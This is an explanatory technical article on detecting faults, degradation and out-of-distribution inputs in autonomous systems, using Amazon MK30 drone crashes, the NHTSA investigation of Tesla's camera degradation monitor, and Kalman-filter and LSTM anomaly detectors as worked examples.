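# Detecting faults and anomalies in autonomous systems with machine learning, and the limits of proving the detection safe

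## What can go wrong in an autonomous system, and what a monitor does

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, interprets what it senses, decides what to do and acts, with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots, uncrewed ships and many spacecraft. Many of these systems contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. A human driver notices a strange vibration or a fogged windscreen and slows down. A machine without a driver needs a monitor to detect such problems. A monitor is a separate function that watches the system while it runs and raises an alarm when something is wrong. The system's response to the alarm is its fallback, which may be to slow down, stop, switch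 to a simpler controller or call a person.

### One drone, four stages

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes autonomous systems with a four-stage model: Sense, Understand, Decide and Act. Sensors record the surroundings. Perception components turn the recordings into objects that the system can reason over, planning components predict possible futures and choose a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone is a useful example of these stages because public records describe many of its mishaps. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone rises on six propellers, cruises on wings at up to 73 miles per hour with a load of up to 5 pounds, and drops its package from about 13 feet.

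The clearest sensing failure came on 16 December 2024, when two MK30 drones at a test range in Oregon cut power to their propellers four minutes apart, at 217 and 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, traces the crashes to lidar, a sensor that estimates altitude by bouncing laser pulses off the ground. After a software update, the lidar gave false readings and the software registered a landing. The previous model also had two metal switches on its underside that the ground pushed in at touchdown, and its software accepted a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon calls this account misleading and says it found ways to replicate the removed switches. Bloomberg also blamed rain, but FLYING notes that the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found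 no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's probable cause, republished in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions only an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

A much more recent crash may have been a failure of interpretation. Gil (2026), in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*, reports from the aviation regulator's preliminary notice that on 20 November 2026 an Amazon MK30 drone struck a fibre-optic cable as it took off after a delivery near Detroit, then hit a garage and became tangled in power lines. Another MK30 had clipped an internet cable during the same manoeuvre in Waco, Texas, a year earlier. Investigators have not established the cause of the Detroit crash. The obvious explanation is that the software failed to detect the cable, since a thin cable fills very few pixels, but it may have detected the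 cable and planned a climb through it anyway.

A failure in the deciding stage led two drones to hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes the board's records, gives the timeline. A ground crew scanned the area at about 06:58 and found no obstructions. A mobile crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. At 09:49 an MK30 on its planned route flew into the crane, and a second MK30 hit it while the crane operator was looking into the first impact. Crews scanned twice a day, so the plan relied on a scan that was nearly three hours old. The failure could also be classed as one of perception, since neither drone avoided a crane standing in clear daylight.

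The shampoo delivery mentioned earlier is an example of a failure of acting. Kimmins (2026) reports in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* that the cable knocked off a propeller. After that, the controller's commands could no longer produce the intended thrust. The drone in Waco suffered only some propeller damage and made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot.

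### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech, people would call all of these "faults" or "failures". The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

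In the Oregon crashes, the software update introduced the fault. It lay dormant until some condition in flight activated it and produced an error, a false altitude in the computer's memory. The altitude function then passed that number to the landing logic, which was a failure of the altitude function and an external fault for the landing logic. This fault produced another error, a record that the drone had landed, so the software cut the motors and the drone as a whole failed. One event can therefore be a failure at one level and a fault at the level above, and people who disagree about whether "the sensor" or "the software" failed may only be disagreeing about where to draw the boundary.

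Many errors never cause a failure. The system may overwrite the bad value before anything uses it, or redundancy may block it, as a two-out-of-three vote blocks a single bad reading. Under the taxonomy, a system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. The Tolleson drones come close to this, since the first flew its planned route at its planned height but the plan was wrong.

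Degradation is a loss of performance, gradual or sudden, that stops short of complete failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe a partial failure that leaves the system in a degraded mode, still offering some of its services. The Waco drone, which was damaged but able to land, is an example.

An error is latent when no signal indicates it, and a monitor's job is to detect it before it causes a failure. The monitor can also make mistakes, either by raising a false alarm when the system is working acceptably or by missing a real failure. A monitor's coverage is the share of a component's dangerous failures that the monitor catches. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls 217 feet (66 metres) in about 3.7 seconds, so an alarm five seconds after the motors stopped would have come after the crash, regardless of the monitor's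 coverage.

Detecting a fault helps only if the system then responds usefully. That response is part of resilience, the ability to maintain an acceptable level of service, or return to it, when faults and surprises occur. By 2008, Laprie had defined resilience as the persistence of dependability through functional, environmental or technological change. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues) applies this definition to autonomous machines. Monitors and fallbacks provide what *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) calls resilience by reaction, which is recovery at run time, as distinct from resilience by design, the resistance that engineers build in beforehand.

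Defences against faults also add parts that can misbehave. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, warns that flexible, complex defences may act in unforeseen and sometimes harmful ways, and that designers have to weigh this risk against the protection they gain. A February 2025 test of the contingent landing function on Amazon's MK30 delivery drone illustrates the risk. According to the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), staff had put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, struck the cart and came to rest. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed into the ground. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident.

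### Unusual and dangerous are different things

Many monitors look for anomalies, which are observations that depart from a stated model of normal behaviour. An anomaly need not be harmful. For example, a drone climbing into a stronger headwind than any in its logs will draw unusual currents through its motors, but it may have no fault.

The reverse case, in which a system is in danger but its readings look normal, is more worrying. The last record of the first Tolleson drone shows it holding a steady easterly heading at its planned height of about 200 feet, some 150 feet short of the crane. A detector trained on the headings and altitudes of earlier flights would have had no anomaly to flag.

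Learned components can fail both outside and inside the conditions they were designed for. Every autonomous system has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which its designers mean it to work, such as weather, light, terrain and traffic. Hodge and colleagues picture the ODD as a region within the whole world, and the learned model as an imperfect approximation of that region. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for a European car, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but in a part that the model covers badly. The detector may also get a sign wrong in a part of the ODD that the model appears to cover well, because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score and the model never learned that sign.

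An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the component's training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one that a particular component gets wrong, whether or not it resembles that data. Hodge and colleagues use OOD more broadly, to include the unlearned sign. Under the narrower definition, a monitor could catch every OOD input and still miss wrong answers on familiar inputs.

Inputs can also drift away from the training data over time. In a covariate shift, the distribution $p(x)$ of inputs $x$ changes, while the relation between inputs and their correct labels $y$, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The usual example is a vision model trained on daytime images and run at night. The same shift occurs when a camera starts to blur or when a car built for American roads is driven in Britain.

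Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that a cable detector misses 1% of cables in daylight and 20% at dusk, and that 5% of its test images show dusk. Its measured miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%.$$

In winter half of the flights take place at dusk, and the miss rate rises to 10.5%. Nobody has touched the detector.

In a semantic shift, the labels change. Hodge and colleagues divide this into label shift and concept shift. In label shift, the label distribution $p(y)$ changes, for instance because a new class of object appears. In concept shift, the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same. If a delivery firm decided that trampolines no longer count as clear ground, its landing-spot detector would undergo a concept shift, even though the gardens looked the same.

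### Why learned components are hard to watch

A monitor can check a motor against its specification, which gives the range of current the motor should draw at a given speed and load. A cable detector has no such specification, because nobody can describe in pixels what every cable looks like against every sky. The training data have to stand in for it, and they have gaps. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) quotes Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, who attribute part of the problem to the environment, which is "difficult, if not impossible to completely model" and which a system observes only through imperfect sensors. A monitor therefore cannot simply compare the detector's output with the right answer, since a system that had the right answer on board would not need the detector.

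The confidence figure that comes with the output is less help than it looks. A typical classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into what look like probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A network that classifies images as open sky, tree or roof might be shown a cable against cloud. If its scores for those classes are 6, 1 and 0, the softmax formula gives open sky a probability of about 99%. The formula only compares the three scores with one another, so it doesn't directly measure how closely the image resembles the training data. Because "cable" is not one of the classes, the full 100% is divided among wrong answers.

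A neural network can give a wrong output without any part of it breaking. When a lidar unit loses power, it stops sending data, and other software can detect that. A neural network performs the same arithmetic on a good image, a smeared one or a black one, and returns a label in the right format and on time. Avižienis and colleagues would call a wrong label returned this way an unsignalled failure, which is the normal kind of failure for a learned component.

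Machine learning is one of the main tools for monitoring the other parts of an autonomous system, as well as a part that needs monitoring itself. To monitor hardware, engineers can train a model on a healthy machine's telemetry, which is its own record of currents, temperatures and positions. The model predicts the next reading, and the difference between the prediction and the measurement, called the residual, stays small until something wears or breaks. A monitor for a perception network usually has no measurement to check the network's output against, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

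The roles overlap in practice, so a lens slowly gathering dirt can register as a hardware fault in one monitor and as a covariate shift in another. Campean and colleagues note that sensors and other physical parts degrade over time, and that learned components handle this less well than uncertainty about the outside world. A learned monitor has the same weaknesses because it is itself a learned component.

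### The safety case and the work behind it

Before such a machine enters service, its developers have to argue that it is safe enough, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A broad claim ("the drone will not injure people on the ground") depends on narrower claims about the detector's miss rate, the monitor's coverage and the fallback's reliability, and each of those depends on tests or analysis. Safety standards, which differ between industries, shape what the argument must contain, and the developers have to maintain it for as long as the system operates. For the monitoring part of the case, engineers first state what the monitor must catch and how quickly. They then build the monitors for sensors, motors and other hardware, for learned perception (where three kinds are in use), and for any learned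 policy that chooses the machine's actions. Next they set the alarm threshold, decide what the system does after an alarm, and test the monitor before anyone relies on it. They work out how much evidence the safety claim needs, write the safety case and submit it for others to judge. Once the system is in service, they check that the monitor is catching the failures it was built to catch.

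## Stating what the monitor must catch, and how quickly

A requirement for a monitor should be specific enough that a test can show when the monitor fails to meet it. "The car shall detect poor visibility" is too vague because a car that detects fog one second before a collision still meets it. To write a more precise requirement, engineers start from a hazard, a situation that can lead to harm. They identify a failure that could cause the hazard and a sign of that failure that the machine can measure. Then they set the coverage, false alarm rate and detection delay that the monitor must achieve, and the fallback that follows an alarm.

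### From a hazard to a requirement

One hazard for a self-driving car that uses cameras on a motorway is running into a stopped lorry. Several failures could cause this, such as a loss of brake pressure or a planner that picks the wrong lane, and each needs its own requirement because each leaves different traces. In the failure considered here, low sun or haze washes out the image, so the perception software misses the lorry and reports a clear road.

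The monitor can use the washed-out image as the sign of this failure, because software can measure the image's contrast or count the pixels stuck at maximum brightness. The missed lorry itself can't be the sign, since nothing else on the car was detecting lorries. Relying on the washed-out image also limits what the monitor will catch. If the perception software misses a pale lorry against a pale sky in a sharp, well-exposed image, the contrast of the whole picture may be normal, in which case the monitor will raise no alarm.

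To set the coverage, engineers compare how often the failure happens with how much harm the developers can accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that glare or haze hides a stopped vehicle once in every 100,000 hours of driving, that a collision follows unless something intervenes, and that the developers will accept one such collision in 10 million hours. Then at most one failure in 100 may get through. The fallback won't always work either. If it succeeds 99.5% of the time after an alarm, the coverage $c$ has to satisfy

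$$c \times 0.995 \ge 0.99,$$

so the monitor must catch about 99.5% of these failures. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to work counts as a miss in this sum.

The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that always raised the alarm would have perfect coverage. How strict the limit should be depends on what the car does after an alarm. A needless message on a screen irritates the driver, but needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Milder braking may matter less. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an inquiry into unexpected deceleration in these cars because it had found little demonstrated hazard. Engineers trade false alarms against misses when they set the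 alarm threshold, but the requirement has to include limits for both.

### The time budget

Detection, decision and response together must take less time than the hazard leaves. For a car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at a constant rate $a$, and whose cameras first show a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, this means

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{respond}} \le \frac{d - v^2/(2a)}{v}.$$

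The term $v^2/(2a)$ is the braking distance. For a car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s (108 km/h), it is 900/12 = 75 m. If haze hides the lorry from the cameras until it is 80 m away, the car has 5 m to spare, which it covers in about 0.17 seconds. A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers five frames in that time, and the brakes need some of that time to build up pressure.

Small overruns can have serious consequences. If the three steps take half a second, the car has only 65 m left for braking and hits the lorry at $\sqrt{900 - 2 \times 6 \times 65} \approx 11$ m/s, or 39 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 150 m, so no monitor could be fast enough to prevent a collision at this speed.

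The calculation changes again when the fallback is a driver, who has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand the situation and start braking. The table adds an assumed takeover time to the half second for detection and decision, and keeps the braking rate at 6 m/s².

| Takeover time | Distance needed to stop from 30 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None (the car brakes itself) | 90 m | 28 m/s (101 km/h) |
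| 2 s | 150 m | 19 m/s (70 km/h) |
| 4 s | 210 m | 14 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 8 s | 330 m | 9 m/s (31 km/h) |

How long a driver needs to take control depends on what they were doing and how noticeable the alert is, so a developer has to measure takeover times with its own car and alerts. The slowest times matter more than the average because the drivers who take longest are the most likely to crash.

If the driver needs four seconds to take over, the car covers the 80 m in 2.7 seconds and hits the lorry at full speed before the driver brakes. An alarm triggered only when the lorry appears is therefore too late for a human fallback. The monitor must respond to the loss of visibility while the cameras can still see 210 m ahead. Any stationary obstacle still out of view is then at least that far away, and the driver has room to stop.

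The requirement might then read: On a dry road at speeds up to 30 m/s, the monitor shall alert the driver within 0.5 seconds, in at least 99.5% of cases, when glare or haze reduces to 210 m the distance at which the cameras can show a stopped vehicle. It shall raise no more than one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving. If the driver has not taken over four seconds after the alert, the car shall brake to a stop. All these figures, including the false alarm rate, are invented, but a test team could check each one.

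### Tesla's degradation detection system

A US investigation of Tesla concerns these same quantities. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a partial automation system that drives the car under the driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it sent its cars a software update with a degradation detection system, a monitor meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

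NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), cites four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. At that point the agency described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

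NHTSA had narrowed the problem to the monitor by the time it closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), alleges that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. The count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one person injured. The same day, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), this is the last investigative step before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall.

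NHTSA writes that the available data "raise concerns", but it has not concluded that the system is defective. It is more definite about the crashes it reviewed, in which it reports that FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its view "and/or" did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. These are two different failures. Failing to recognise glare at all is a coverage problem, which better detection might fix. If the system recognised the glare but warned too late, the problem is delay, which could lie in the detector, in the rule for issuing alerts or in a threshold set high to avoid false alarms. NHTSA has not published how many of the nine crashes involved each failure.

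Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions in which the system missed the degraded state or gave the driver too little time to react. NHTSA adds that in each of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor therefore failed in the same crashes as the perception software it was checking.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, since an earlier alert could affect a crash by slowing the car before impact, or by giving the driver an extra second that still wasn't enough. Even if the update would have prevented all three, the analysis leaves six crashes that it would not have changed. NHTSA's second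 summary under the title *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, extends the agency's concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Nine may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit of numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. According to a 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's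 office, a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communication equipment sends no data to Tesla's automated reporting system. If this happens often, the most severe crashes are the most likely to be missing from the count.

Even a complete list of crashes is not enough to calculate the monitor's coverage, because it leaves out the times when the monitor warned in time and the driver slowed down and avoided a crash. The calculation requires knowing how often the cameras became dangerously degraded across all the driving, whether or not a crash followed.

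### The timing questions

In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for the parts of the time budget almost item by item. For each condition that leads FSD to hand control to the driver, and for each level of severity, it wants to know:

- the time from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it;
- the time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
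- the time from first detection to any alert;
- the time from the alert to disengagement;
- any braking, steering or other control action at or before disengagement.

It also includes the question of which conditions the system cannot recognise. Anyone writing a requirement for a new monitor could use this list as a template and add a maximum for each interval.

For each crash, NHTSA asks how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact. It had already asked Tesla this in November 2024, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), but it has published none of the intervals. "Immediately before the crash" could mean half a second or three seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 75 m in the 2.5 seconds between the two, which is the whole braking distance in the earlier example.

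The agency also changed how recently FSD must have been engaged for a crash to count, from within 30 seconds of the crash in 2024 to within 15 seconds in 2026. If FSD disengaged 20 seconds before an impact, the crash would count only under the older definition. Twenty seconds is longer than any takeover time in the table above, so the shorter window probably loses few cases in which a late handover was to blame.

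Other NHTSA questions concern the driver's part of the time budget. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks what testing supported the change. A driver looking at the road, or at a phone, may notice a silent yellow message late or not at all, and any delay uses up the same time budget as a slow detector. The agency also asks for Tesla's research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. Finally, it asks how changes meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and the needless braking that follows, affected the rates of correct and missed detections.

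### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla says FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, quoted those instructions in a 2025 email to the company. If drivers follow them, the monitor matters less, because someone already watching the road will see a fog bank without an alert and can brake within an ordinary reaction time instead of the time needed for a full takeover.

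This argument has two difficulties. A driver with the sun visor down may see the road well while glare blinds the cameras, and so have no reason to suspect a problem. Drivers may also not know what Tesla expects of them. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Tesla's publicity may have added to this confusion. NHTSA lists 15 public statements, including Tesla's post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks the company whether each implies more capability than the system has.

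Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. The agency has asked for the test results and for an assessment of whether the capability would have improved the response in each crash. Removing glare would still leave fog and dust, which are also under investigation.

Tesla's detailed defence, if it has made one, is not public. Tesla sent NHTSA a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) with its first answers, asking the agency to keep the marked material secret permanently because competitors could use it. It requested the same protection for an entire later response, so no public version of that response exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla did not answer a request for comment when the investigation opened, according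 to Transport Topics' *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Under Investigation by NHTSA*.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. A few days earlier, the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the crash-by-crash data and the questions about false detections. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) kept the August deadline for the detection and alert intervals. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no recall, no closing decision and no public answer from Tesla on the timing. The agency is also examining six more recent crashes that may be related.

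### Faults to look for in a requirement

The time limit is the easiest part of a requirement to leave out unnoticed, because words such as "promptly" and "appropriately" often take the place of a number. An average delay can also mislead. A monitor that raises 95 alarms after 0.1 seconds and five after 4 seconds has an average delay of about 0.3 seconds, yet in those five cases a car at 30 m/s travels 120 m before the alarm. The requirement should set a limit that nearly all alarms must meet and define when timing starts. In the Tesla letter, it starts when the obscurity comes into view. Starting it when the software first registers a problem would leave out the time taken to register it, which is the slowest part.

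Nobody can work out what delay is acceptable if the requirement states no fallback. "Alert the driver" is an incomplete fallback because it leaves open who controls the car until the driver takes over. If the system disengages one second after the alert and the driver takes four seconds to respond, nobody is driving for three seconds, and at 30 m/s the car covers 90 m in that time.

The monitor will be unable to detect some conditions, and the requirement should name them so that the developers can exclude them from the operational design domain or find another way to catch them. A monitor that checked only heading and altitude, for example, could not have detected the crane that two Amazon drones hit in Arizona. For a learned monitor, the training data give a first indication of which conditions it may miss. NHTSA has asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to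 train and test two versions of its "Vision Failsafe". If one of those conditions were almost absent from the data, a good overall score would be weak evidence that the monitor works in that condition.

The hardest fault to remove from a monitor is dependence on the sensor it judges. A camera image can reveal some of its own defects, such as a large patch of saturated pixels. But haze that hides everything beyond 80 m may leave a smooth, pale image that looks much like an empty road under a bright sky, and software that uses only that image may classify the view as clear. A separate source of evidence helps. Radar could detect an object where the cameras show none, or a map could give the position of a road sign that the cameras should have detected by now.

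Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued against the radar. He told Electrek in messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice and ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek's editor replied that suitable radars were already available. The agency has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks bears on what the company understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek takes the title as near-proof that Tesla's engineers had found radar safer, but the contents are not public. Musk's objection does identify a real problem, because when two sensors disagree, the car must either brake for an obstacle that may not exist or carry on towards one that may. A requirement that adds a second sensor therefore also needs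 a false alarm limit for the combination.

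## Detecting faults and wear in sensors, motors and other hardware

A failing motor usually shows several signs of trouble, unlike a camera blinded by haze, which may leave little trace in its own data. The motor runs hotter, draws more current or produces less thrust than it should, and the machine's telemetry records much of this many times a second. Engineers can turn telemetry into alarms with several methods, which require different amounts of knowledge about the machine and data from it. A limit check needs one figure from a data sheet, while a residual test needs equations that describe how the machine behaves. A neural network trained on old telemetry can do without equations if it has a long record of healthy operation.

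Detection establishes only that something is wrong. Diagnosis identifies the part at fault, and prognosis estimates how long that part will last. A drone that has just lost a propeller needs detection and diagnosis within a fraction of a second. For a slowly wearing bearing, the operator mainly wants to know whether it will last until the next overhaul.

### Limit checks

The simplest monitor, a limit check, raises an alarm when a reading leaves a fixed range, for instance when a motor gets hotter than 90°C. Spacecraft control rooms still depend on limit checks. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) explains that they remain in use because they need little computing power, suit almost any channel and are easy to understand. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*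 (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers usually find the more sophisticated anomalies by hand, which is expensive and error-prone.

Fixed limits miss many faults because the readings stay within range. *A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk-Informed Anomaly Detection* (Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen, 2023) sets out the usual classification of anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a reading that is odd compared with all the others, such as a current of 40 amps in a motor that normally draws no more than 20. A limit of 20 amps would catch this reading, but the other two types can occur below it. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its circumstances, such as a current of 15 amps during a gentle descent, when that current would be normal in a climb. A collective anomaly is a group of readings that are odd together, such as a current that swings rapidly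 between 8 and 12 amps.

### Residuals from a physical model

A physical model uses the machine's commands and recent motion to predict what its sensors should read if it is healthy. The monitor then tests the residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the measurement.

Engineers often compute the prediction with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a machine's state and of the uncertainty in that estimate. At each step the filter predicts the new state, works out what the sensors should read, and then corrects the state when the real readings arrive. The residual at step $k$, known as the innovation, and its expected covariance are

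$$\nu_k = z_k - H\hat{x}_{k|k-1}, \qquad S_k = H P_{k|k-1} H^\top + R.$$

Here $z_k$ holds the readings, $\hat{x}_{k|k-1}$ is the predicted state, $H$ converts a state into expected readings, $P_{k|k-1}$ is the uncertainty of the predicted state and $R$ is the sensor noise. The monitor combines the innovations into one number, which weighs each against the size it would have by chance:

$$d_k^2 = \nu_k^\top S_k^{-1} \nu_k.$$

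If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, $d_k^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are readings. With three readings, $d_k^2$ exceeds 16.27 in one out of 1,000 tests of a healthy machine.

A small four-rotor drone, the Parrot Bebop 2, gives a worked example. Strack van Schijndel, Sun and de Visser (2021), in *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors*, model the thrust of rotor $i$ as

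$$T_i = c_T\, k_i\, \omega_i^2,$$

where $c_T$ is a constant, $\omega_i$ is the rotor's speed and $k_i$ is its effectiveness, which is 1 for a healthy rotor and 0 for one that produces no thrust. With their parameters, the drone hovers when each rotor turns at about 700 radians per second, or 6,700 revolutions per minute. Each rotor then contributes 2.45 m/s² of lift, and 49 rad/s² of roll and of pitch acceleration, which the other rotors cancel.

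Suppose that a chipped propeller loses 20% of its thrust. The roll and pitch accelerations each depart from the prediction by 9.8 rad/s², and the lift by 0.49 m/s². If the innovations normally have standard deviations of 4 rad/s², 4 rad/s² and 0.5 m/s² (invented figures) and are independent, the fault contributes

$$\left(\tfrac{9.8}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{9.8}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{0.49}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 13$$

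to $d^2$. This is below 16.27, and once noise is added, a single test catches the fault only about four times in ten. A 30% loss contributes 29, and a lost propeller 324, so larger faults are easy to catch.

The monitor can detect smaller losses by adding up the results of several tests. A 10% loss adds only 3.2 to each result, but the sum over ten tests averages about 62, above the limit of 59.7 that gives the same false alarm rate. At 50 tests a second, waiting for ten results delays detection by 0.2 seconds. If the monitor tested each reading separately at that speed, one false alarm in 1,000 tests would mean one every 20 seconds, so a real drone needs a much stricter limit.

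A limit check might never find the chipped propeller, because the flight controller levels the drone by speeding up the weak rotor by about 12%, which is well within its normal range. The residual remains because the model uses the measured rotor speeds to predict the drone's motion, and at those speeds a healthy drone would roll instead of hovering level.

The residual is a reliable sign of a fault only if the model is accurate, however. A gust or an unusually heavy parcel also makes the drone depart from the prediction. Engineers can allow for this with a larger $S$, but small faults then become harder to detect. The filter can also hide a fault. If its state includes an estimate of the wind, it may treat the lost thrust as a steady downdraught, and the innovation then shrinks back to normal.

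### Finding which motor has failed

The chi-square test discards the direction of the innovation, which is needed to diagnose the fault. When the front-left rotor weakens, for example, the drone tilts towards its front-left corner, and weakness in any other rotor produces a different combination of roll and pitch.

Strack van Schijndel and colleagues use this by estimating the four effectiveness factors as the state of a Kalman filter. Their monitor declares a rotor failed when the estimated probability that its factor $k_i$ is below 0.25 exceeds 90%. To test it on real failures, the team removed the friction from the propeller locks, so that a propeller flew off when its motor slowed sharply. They recorded 33 flights with 26 ejections, some of them in a wind tunnel at up to 10 m/s. With the chosen settings, the monitor detected every ejection without false alarms, and 95% of the detection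 delays were between 28 and 132 milliseconds.

These were sudden, total losses, like the one that followed the Amazon drone's collision with a cable near Detroit. The monitor would not report the chipped propeller in the example above, because a $k_i$ of 0.8 is far from 0.25. The filter also estimates four factors from only three measurements, so its estimates become less certain when the drone is hardly manoeuvring.

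*Nonlinear MPC with Motor Failure Identification and Recovery* (2020) applies a similar idea to a six-motor aircraft. Its filter estimates a health variable for each motor and converts it into the thrust the motor can deliver. A controller can use this figure for planning, so it is more useful than an alarm that indicates only that some motor is weak.

### Learning what normal looks like

Engineers don't write equations for every one of the thousands of channels on a satellite. They can instead use machine learning to learn normal behaviour from records. In supervised detection, they train a classifier on labelled examples of faults. Spahic and colleagues consider this irrelevant in practice for many applications because the faults are not known beforehand. Semi-supervised methods train only on normal data, and unsupervised methods use no labels.

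A forecasting network predicts the next reading from recent telemetry and treats a large prediction error as a possible fault. Hundman and colleagues built the best-known example at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for the Soil Moisture Active Passive (SMAP) satellite and the Mars rover Curiosity. They used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry information forward between steps of a sequence. Each channel had its own small network, with two hidden layers of 80 units. The inputs were the channel's last 250 time steps and a record of which modules had sent or received commands, so the network could learn, for example, that a heater warms up after someone switches it on.

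The system smoothed the prediction errors because even normal jumps in a signal make them spike briefly. It then chose the threshold that would most reduce the mean and spread of the errors if everything above it were removed, with a penalty for flagging too much. A pruning step cancelled alarms whose peaks were barely higher than the next highest error.

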